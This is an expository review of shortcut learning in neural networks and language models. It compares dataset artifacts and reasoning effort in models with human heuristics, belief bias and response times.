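Zech and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. A network still processes the whole image at that size, but shrinking can remove small signs of disease and leave the network more dependent on other clues.

Radiologists, like networks, use context as well as signs of disease. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from both the patient's symptoms and the X-ray, and a radiologist can learn from a referral note what another doctor suspects. Networks can pick up similar information indirectly. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier, approved for medical use in Europe, that learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma. Like a referral note, a surgeon's mark may be evidence that somebody already found the spot suspicious.

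Radiologists in the screening experiment seem to have adjusted to how common cancer was, much as Zech's network did with pneumonia. They apparently did so within a single session, whereas the network's weights still reflected the pneumonia rates at its training hospitals when it read X-rays from Indiana.

A radiologist who reads a referral note knows where the information came from and can give it less weight if it seems unreliable. Someone who sees only a network's score can't tell how much of it reflects the lungs rather than the type of scanner. If the score is already higher because the patient was scanned with a portable scanner, which suggests severe illness, a doctor who raises the estimate for the same reason counts that evidence twice.

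## Clues left by annotators in language inference data

The surgeons who marked suspicious spots on patients' skin unintentionally left a clue in the photographs. Language datasets can contain such clues too, because people often write the examples as well as label them.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence called the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with the premise, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so its label is neutral.

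These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reprint in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. SNLI's makers showed photo captions to crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. This produced about 550,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset, has about 425,000 pairs collected in the same way, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

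### Answering without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier receives only the second sentence, so it cannot do the task as intended. If the hypotheses contained no clues, it could do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. Gururangan and his team trained fastText, a simple program that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where the most common label is right about 35% of the time.

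This was possible because the workers used the same few devices again and again.

| Label | What the writers did | Telltale words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | made the premise vaguer | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least |
| Neutral | added a purpose, a cause or a detail | because, tall, sad, favorite |
| Contradiction | negated the premise or named an incompatible activity | nobody, no, never, sleeping |

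For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the annotator wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding that she wanted to help provide for her family. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their examples include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose, "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue, as about half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

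The strength of a telltale word $w$ is the share of its appearances that come with a particular label $l$:

$$P(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, calculated how often pairs of words in SNLI appeared with each label. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" appeared in a contradiction 86% of the time. For "a cat" the figure was 85%, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Román Jaimes also trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model from 2020, with and without the premise. It got 89.4% right with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis.

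Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and got 69.0% right on SNLI. On a dataset whose hypotheses were generated from automatic templates, it got 86.6% right, above the best published result of 80.6%. So clues can arise even when nobody writes the hypotheses by hand. Some may reflect ordinary knowledge of the world. For example, one hypothesis in that dataset states that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is likely to be true whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues consider using such knowledge more defensible than using accidents of the data.

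### Whether a full model relies on the clues

If a model scores well when given only the hypothesis, the data contain clues, but a model given both sentences may answer without using them. Román Jaimes suggests that accuracy up to 61.6% probably comes from the clues. This doesn't follow, because a model could answer the same examples correctly by comparing the two sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues offer better evidence. They split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which fastText classified correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences got 93.4% of the easy examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons, but a gap of 21 points suggests that the network relied on the clues. It almost certainly also used the premise, since 72.7% is about twice the accuracy of guessing.

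Román Jaimes tested this more directly by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" is true when the premise describes two boys on a trampoline, but false when the premise is edited to put the trampoline indoors. A classifier that ignored the premise would give both versions the same answer, so it could never get both right. ELECTRA got both right in 63.5% of cases, although Román Jaimes had picked hypotheses with telltale phrases. Further training on such pairs raised this to 81.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples by only a point, to 88.4%.

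### What the writers and the networks saved

Gururangan's team suggest that workers used stock patterns to write quickly. This is plausible because crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, and "Nobody is in a pool" takes less thought than inventing a new scene. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the finished sentences, not from timing the writers.

"Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool, so the worker who wrote it followed the instructions. Reusing such devices saved the writers effort on each sentence, but it made many contradictions look alike. A network trained on them can reduce much of its loss by learning that "nobody" means contradiction, before it learns how the two sentences relate.

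The clues are hard to remove afterwards. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new clue. Gururangan's team think balancing telltale words across the labels may be better. Román Jaimes's method does this by pairing the same hypothesis with premises that give it different labels.

### Hypotheses written by language models

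Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. The sentences looked good, and the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's.

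But the labels were even easier to predict from the new hypotheses alone than from the human ones. Without the premise, versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified 72% of the human hypotheses, 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama-2's and 96% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set.

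A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of new human-written ones. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same strategies as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

This complicates the explanation that people use stock phrases to save effort. A standard language model does about as much computation to write a stock phrase as an original one of the same length. The models may have learned these devices from human writing, possibly including SNLI itself. They also seem to have copied from the instructions, where many of the telltale words appear. All three models are now old, and newer ones may write more varied sentences.

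### When every word matches

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot reveal them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS for three of these. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it predicts that the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it predicts that the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

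HANS contains 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. The heuristics always predict "entailment", which is right for half of the pairs. The test combines neutral and contradiction into one label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each heuristic, the table gives an example of a mistake, how often the heuristic was right in the MultiNLI training data, and how BERT did on the HANS pairs where the heuristic was wrong.

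| Heuristic | Premise | Wrong conclusion | Right in training | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 of 2,419 cases | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 of 1,346 cases | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 of 1,062 cases | 16% |

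BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got 84% right on that dataset's own test. On HANS, it got at least 95% right on examples where the heuristics gave the right answer. Three older networks got between 1% and 11% right on examples where the heuristics gave the wrong answer.

The overlap heuristic may also come from the crowd workers. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If each label were equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses containing only premise words would be entailments. MultiNLI shows a similar pattern, and only 261 of its roughly 393,000 training pairs contradict the heuristic. In about half of those, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", so a network could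 handle them with a separate rule about negation.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. Other research had found it good at matching subjects with verbs, which requires some ability to tell a subject from an object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on MultiNLI. As with the birds on water and land, the model had useful information that ordinary training had not led it to use.

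The added pairs could also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, the team left out the pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis but kept those in which it doesn't. BERT then got 0% right on the kind left out. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

### The human baseline

Crowd workers got 76% of a sample of HANS pairs right, and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Someone following the heuristics would have got nearly all the entailment pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, so McCoy's team conclude that the heuristics probably didn't cause people's errors.

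This baseline comes from fairly careful people. The team included ten very easy control questions, such as whether a sentence follows from itself, and excluded anyone who got one wrong. That removed 105 people and left 95. Those who remained spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each example, while those excluded spent 4.2. The hurried people might have relied more on word overlap, or they might just have clicked at random.

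Particular sentences could also mislead people without this showing in the averages. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader may at first think the man hunted the deer, then find that "the deer" is the subject of "ran". As McCoy's team note, some people who read a similar sentence, "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", later said that Jerry had played the violin. HANS includes sentences of this type, and BERT got only 10% of them right.

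### How people misread passive sentences

People also make mistakes with short sentences that contain no such trap. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played people sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked who had done the action or who it had been done to. People reversed the roles in implausible passive sentences about 25% of the time, according to *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?* They did better with plausible passives, but plausibility made no difference to their accuracy with active sentences such as "The man bit the dog".

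Ferreira explained this with two heuristics. One is to take the first noun as the doer and the second as the person or thing acted on. The other is to choose the meaning that best fits what the listener knows about the world. For "The dog was bitten by the man", both suggest that the dog did the biting. A full grammatical analysis competes with these heuristics and usually overrides them. This account is part of a broader idea called good-enough processing. The review *Good enough processing* explains that detailed analysis takes a lot of resources and is often unnecessary, so people analyse a sentence only as deeply as the task requires.

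Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 24 of the original sentences, each followed by a yes-or-no question. After "The angler was caught by the fish", for instance, the question might be whether the fish was the catcher. The 72 people got 88% right after plausible sentences and 79% after implausible ones, and 86% after active sentences and 80% after passives. Guessing would give 50%. In the original experiments, implausibility reduced accuracy more for passives than for actives, but that difference was not significant here.

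After each sentence, people also described an unrelated drawing. Speakers tend to reuse a grammatical form they have just heard. In their descriptions, people used the passive more often after plausible passives and, surprisingly, after implausible actives. Some listeners may have mentally changed "The fish caught the angler" into "The fish was caught by the angler".

It isn't clear when people make this mistake. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) had 120 people read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by one in which the peasant rode home. Readers who had reversed the roles should have slowed down at the second sentence, because they would have thought the peasant was dead. The reading times suggest that people don't misread the sentences at first, so the errors may arise later, when people have to remember who did what and answer a question.

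A rival explanation is that listeners correct what sounds like a slip of the tongue. They compare possible intended sentences $s_i$ for the sentence they perceived, $s_p$:

$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i) \times P(s_i \to s_p)$$

The last term is the probability that a slip turned one sentence into the other. Suppose speakers mean that a dog bit a man 1,000 times as often as the reverse, and they accidentally swap the nouns once in 200 sentences. Then the odds are about 5 to 1 that someone who says "The dog was bitten by the man" meant that the dog bit the man. In ordinary conversation, the supposed mistake of understanding it that way would often be the better interpretation.

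*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* tested this account in German, where the articles can show who does what and the object can come first. People often gave non-literal answers about implausible object-first sentences, but hardly ever about implausible subject-first ones. This fits the idea that they suspected swapped articles, because undoing the swap would turn an unusual object-first sentence into an ordinary subject-first one. But Ferreira's word-order heuristic would lead to the same pattern, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

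### Reversing the roles and ignoring them

A person who relies on word order and a network that relies on word overlap may both wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. But they should differ on whether the actor paid the doctor. A person who has misread the sentence should reject that claim, while a network that relies on overlap should accept it. On HANS pairs with a passive premise, BERT answered "entailment" whether the hypothesis reversed the roles or kept them, so it got 0% of the first kind right and 100% of the second.

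BERT also failed with active sentences. It always accepted conclusions such as "The artist mentioned the senators" from "The senators mentioned the artist". The human word-order heuristic gives the right answer here. So BERT seems to have ignored who did what to whom, whereas people who make mistakes with passives seem to work out the roles but sometimes reverse them.

McCoy and colleagues chose people and actions that made sense in any combination, so HANS couldn't test whether anyone relied on plausibility. Relying on plausibility when reading resembles belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

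If the theory of good-enough processing is right, people can also choose to analyse a sentence more carefully when the task requires it. BERT could not do this because it is a static network.

### Which shortcuts persist

Current language models are far larger than BERT. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters. It reported F1 scores, which combine how many cases of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The models scored between 77 and 88 with both sentences and between 21 and 29 without the premise.

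The paper takes this as evidence that the hypotheses contain no simple clues, because guessing would score about 33, but that conclusion may be too strong. With no premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer to almost anything, and a model that always gave it would have an average F1 of only about 17 if the labels were equally common. If the models had not trained on SEA-NLI's labels, they also could not have learned clues specific to this dataset, the way fastText learned SNLI's. The scores do show that the models' good results depended on the premise.

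*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically searched for shortcuts in trained text classifiers. A language model suggested possible cues in MultiNLI, such as a negative word in the hypothesis, and a statistical test selected ten that predicted a label. Another language model then edited examples to remove a cue without changing the right answer. If the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue, the classifier had been using that cue. Of 100 edits checked, 94 preserved the right answer.

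BERT used nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a 2019 version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, used six, and did not use three cues for contradiction that BERT used. RoBERTa also answered 74.5% of HANS correctly, compared with about 52% for BERT. Neither model used one of the strongest cues in the data, a word like "always" in the premise paired with "never" in the hypothesis.

Better pretraining did not help with every shortcut. The researchers also trained both models to detect toxic online comments, which mention some social groups more often than harmless comments do. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest accuracy was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, although BERT averaged 92.6%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced examples raised the lowest accuracy to about 72% for both models.

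Similar cues exist in data about the quality of chatbots' answers. Reward models score such answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. In RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals helped predict which answers counted as better or worse, depending on the type of question. They did not test whether any reward model uses these cues. An apologetic refusal may be a legitimate sign of a good answer when the request is dangerous.

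## Believable conclusions and the price of thinking longer

Listeners who hear "The dog was bitten by the man" and think the dog did the biting let plausibility override grammar. Plausibility can override logic too. Compare two arguments:

- All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly.
- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.

The first argument is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The second is invalid because its premises could be true even if none of the readers who write essays were students. People often reject arguments like the first because the conclusion is false, and accept arguments like the second because the conclusion is obviously true.

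Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether arguments were logically valid, and varied both the logic of the arguments and the believability of their conclusions. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues report in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

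Judging an argument by its conclusion is often reasonable outside the laboratory. Someone who rejects the penguin argument is right that something is wrong with it, since not all birds can fly. This habit leads to mistakes when the task is to judge only the logic.

### Three tasks for people and language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several language models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, three kinds of new problems. The easiest was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logical ending, that seas are smaller than puddles, is absurd. The second was to judge whether arguments like the two above were valid. The third was the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that most people get wrong.

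People and models both did well on the sentences, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On the arguments, people and all the models were more accurate when logic and believability pointed to the same answer. Most of the bias came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. When a conclusion was unbelievable, people and three of the five models were more sensitive to the logic, but Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 were not. In both tasks, the models tended to do worse on the problems that people did worse on, even among problems of the same type.

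The team also compared the models' confidence with people's response times. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so one can measure its confidence by how far the top answer is ahead of the next:

$$\text{confidence} = \log P(\text{top answer}) - \log P(\text{second answer})$$

Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a confidence of 2.2, while 55% and 45% give 0.2. The team first corrected the probabilities for how likely each answer was without the question. On both the sentences and the arguments, models were less confident when the right conclusion contradicted common beliefs. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer, even after the team accounted for the type of problem and whether the model was right. The link with response times was clear for the sentences but only just significant for the arguments.

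In the Wason task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The right choice is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 can break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. They do better with some familiar rules. For example, when the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21, more of them correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

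People and models differed most on this task. They had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The large models generally did better than people, and two of them beat chance even on arbitrary rules. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, or both letters or both numbers. Models made these mistakes less often but were more likely than people to pick a card like F, which can't break the rule.

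Some of this difference may come from the method. Without the correction to the probabilities, the models' mistakes sometimes looked more like people's. People could also change their selection before moving on, while the models had to give both cards at once.

### A shared bias without a shared cost

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired belief bias. Models may have copied people's mistakes from the human-written text they learn from. Or relying on believability may itself be useful, because most situations people meet are believable, and so is most of the text a model learns to predict.

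Neither explanation involves saving effort. In the main experiments the models answered without writing out any reasoning, so they did about the same amount of computation whether or not an argument's conclusion was believable. Even if people favor believable conclusions to save effort, models can show the same bias for a different reason.

*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) cites an experiment in which people relied more on believability when they had limited time. This is better evidence that thinking longer takes people effort, and it fits the idea that they take some shortcuts to save that effort each time they reason.

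Hurrying can also cause mistakes when there is no shortcut to take. Prystawski and Goodman taught 162 people how five lights on a machine were connected in a chain. Each light either always matched its neighbour or was always in the opposite state. People then saw the state of one light and had to predict the state of another, up to four steps away. Half had five seconds per question and the others had no limit.

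Suppose someone works along the chain and makes a mistake at each step with probability $p$. A light can only be on or off, so a second mistake cancels the first. The probability of the right answer after $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1 + (1 - 2p)^n}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.1, accuracy falls from 90% at one step to 70% at four. If hurrying raises $p$ to 0.25, accuracy falls from 75% to 53%, which is close to guessing.

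Hurried people were less accurate at every distance, including on neighbouring lights, which they had practised. The researchers had expected them to do fairly well on neighbours and guess the rest, but people seem to have gone through the same steps less carefully. The experiment probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because running out of time counted as a mistake.

### Models that vary their effort

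Reasoning models generate intermediate text before answering, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes 2,000 tokens does roughly ten times as much computation as one that writes 200. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, and the models learn to write more when a problem is harder, so their effort varies from question to question, as people's does.

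MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how much effort people and reasoning models put into seven kinds of problem. They measured the models' effort in tokens because running time depends mostly on the hardware. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort. The most demanding problems were ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

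Within each kind of problem, questions that took people longer also tended to take the model DeepSeek-R1 more tokens. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, and a similar pattern for dilemmas about content moderation. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average correlation as 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times. The correlation between the averages for the seven kinds of problem was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven points, which range from simple sums to long puzzles.

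### Long questions and hard questions

A long question takes people longer to read and may lead a model to write more, so length alone could produce a correlation between the two. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one of the 160 questions, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better of the two explanations is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

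Among the 120 people who took part, the length of a question and the time it took had a correlation of 0.67. If token counts had a correlation of 0.6 with length, then length alone could produce a correlation of about 0.4 between tokens and response times (0.67 × 0.6). A partial correlation removes this contribution:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

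Here $x$ is the number of tokens, $y$ the response time and $z$ the length of the question, all on logarithmic scales. After this correction, the correlation was still 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B, the lowest of the seven reasoning models. The match between people and models therefore goes beyond question length, but it is modest. Even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the remaining variation in response times unexplained.

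Arthur argues that this task is a particularly good test because its story questions don't have a logical form that a model could recognise as hard. When a task does have such forms, a model might learn to write more whenever it sees one, without doing more useful work. Some of the story questions may be ambiguous, though. On the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people chose the official answer only 48% of the time, slightly below chance. Both people and models could spend longer on a question because neither explanation is clearly better.

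Models may not need special training for reasoning to show the match. DeepSeek-V3, a standard model that Arthur told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, and the gap between this and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance. Single runs understate the match because the length of one trace (the text a model writes before answering) is partly random. When Arthur had GPT-OSS-20B choose words more randomly and averaged its token counts over 25 runs, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

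### Arithmetic under different effort settings

Hu and Wang asked whether the match depends on a model's reasoning effort setting. They gave six of de Varda's seven tasks to two GPT-OSS models, each at low, medium and high effort. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across tasks and models, but barely changed with the setting. They did not correct these figures for length.

They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort among problems, and that the effort setting only sets an upper limit on that effort. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic the traces were about equally long at low and high effort. The experiment therefore can't show how a real change in effort would affect the match, and the statistical tests for a difference between settings were inconclusive.

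Their arithmetic comparisons are more informative. A sum that requires carrying, such as 27 + 15, is harder than 22 + 15 but just as long. People took longer on sums with carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not reliably longer when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. Other comparisons varied the operation, the size of the numbers, or how many numbers there were. Across all the comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 cases. This would be hard to explain if the models only wrote more in response to longer questions.

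Hu and Wang also describe models that learned to reason by copying the written steps of a reasoning model. Their token counts matched people's response times much less closely than the original model's did, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. Learning to produce text that looks like reasoning evidently isn't enough for a close match. Models may learn where extra work is useful from being rewarded for correct answers.

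### Words that don't exist

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reports no general match for one task. It used results from two experiments in which Italian speakers judged the meanings of invented words. In one, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo", and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones.

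In each experiment, the team compared 60 people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, under two sets of instructions. The eight correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time.

Each experiment had only 50 questions, so the team could easily have missed a correlation as weak as the lowest ones in Arthur's data. The task could also explain the result, because nobody can work out the meaning of "mavinchi" step by step, as they could with arithmetic, and the people answered by intuition. When both options were invented words, the two reasoning models agreed with people's choices at close to chance level. The models and the people were probably using different cues, in which case there is little reason to expect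 the same questions to be hard for both.

### Giving up and carrying on

A correlation across problems can also hide differences between attempts at the same problem. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda's project to look for such differences. On a set of 400 ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The models showed the opposite pattern, with longer traces on failed attempts. Yet puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

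Some people seem to give up. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts contained a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. A stuck model tends to keep writing instead. Its failed traces on these puzzles also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

On intuitive reasoning questions, the differences went in the same directions, although the difference for people could be due to chance. The pattern was less clear for relational reasoning, which involves working out how items are related. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts took longer than failed ones for both. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task, so those results are uncertain.

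The results show that people and models can spend more effort on the same problems but differ in when they stop. They don't show that a given person would have succeeded by continuing, or that a given model would have done better by stopping. The human attempts at each puzzle came from different people, and those who kept going may have been more skilled or motivated. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so comparing attempts at the same puzzle means comparing different models.

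### What a token count measures

A token count is a reasonable measure of how much computation a model did, but a less reliable measure of how much reasoning the question required. MIT News reports that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. Arthur cites research in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, and other research in which models reasoned without writing any words.

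Hu and Wang summarise related objections from critics of de Varda's study. One group found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length about problems as easy as 2 + 2. They suspect that models have learned a wordy style and are not adjusting their effort to the problem. Another critic pointed out that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms. De Varda's team accept the second point but maintain that the match in effort is real and needs explaining.

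Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show how written steps can lose their connection to the answer. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with one intermediate step, using numbers that wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. For example, the model works out 2 × 9 − 19 by first writing 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. They put random errors into some of the training questions and intermediate steps but kept the answers correct.

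When errors in the steps were rare enough, the models learned to calculate the answer from the step they had written. In one experiment, 10% of the steps had a number replaced at random, but only 1% of the questions did. The model first learned to rely on the step, which gave it an accuracy of about 90%. With more training, it learned to calculate the answer directly from the question and reached about 99%. It still wrote the step, using the same number of tokens, but the step now had almost no influence on the answer.

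Simplicity bias seems to explain why the model relied on the step first. Reaching the answer takes one operation from the step but two from the question. When the team made the questions more complicated, models tolerated more errors in the steps before they began to ignore the steps.

The team also tested whether a shortcut makes a model more likely to skip the step. They used problems of the form $(a - b) \times c$, with numbers that wrap around at 38, and treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of $c$. For example, if $c$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. On these problems, the model more often gave the right answer after writing a wrong step, and changing the step had less effect on its answer.

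The researchers conclude that the model skipped the step more often when it could use a shortcut. That may be true, but their measures would show the same difference for a model that always followed the step. When $c$ is 0, a wrong value for $a - b$ still leads to the right answer, and when $c$ is 19, it does about half the time. The experiment with random errors is better evidence that a model can write a step without using it.

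### Paying to resist a nudge

Reasoning tokens also cost money, so avoiding some shortcuts has a measurable price. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes with the contents hidden, can pay to reveal one cell at a time, and then chooses a basket. Some prizes are worth more than others. A nudge is a feature of the display that makes one choice easier or more noticeable without ruling out the rest.

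One nudge offered the player a default basket at the start, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time, whereas stronger reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people.

Accepting the default was often a good shortcut, because it saved the cost of revealing cells. People earned an average of 175 points with a default and 161 without one, and nearly all the models earned about the same as people. Another nudge suggested a basket at random, so accepting it had no general advantage. People accepted 35% of the suggestions made at the start, and eight of the models accepted significantly more. Always accepting what the game offers would work well with defaults but not with suggestions, so earnings on defaults alone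 can't show whether a model is doing this.

More reasoning reduced the effect of most nudges on the strongest models. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. At medium effort, it accepted defaults less often than people did, and its response to suggestions no longer differed significantly from theirs. For games with a default, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost more than 100 times as much. GPT-5's effort setting clearly changed how much computation the model did, unlike the GPT-OSS setting in Hu and Wang's experiment.

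Reasoning didn't help in every case. A third nudge made it cheaper to reveal cells for one prize, which wasn't always the most valuable. When the nudge pointed to the wrong prize, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it more often at medium reasoning effort than at low. Accepting fewer defaults isn't always an improvement either, since defaults were good on average. All these models are now old, and newer ones may need less reasoning to resist nudges.

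GPT-5 could avoid this kind of shortcut by checking whether a basket was worth choosing, but every check took extra computation. A person is in a similar position when they could examine an argument's logic but judge it by its conclusion to save effort.

### Searching the web to do a sum

A model can also learn a shortcut that makes it do more work. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. They then tested the model on mathematical problems with and without the cue.

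The table shows how often the model searched the web during these problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and DeepMath is harder. The last column comes from models trained with a penalty for unnecessary searches.

| Cue | Test | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | With cue, after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
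| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Instruction about answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
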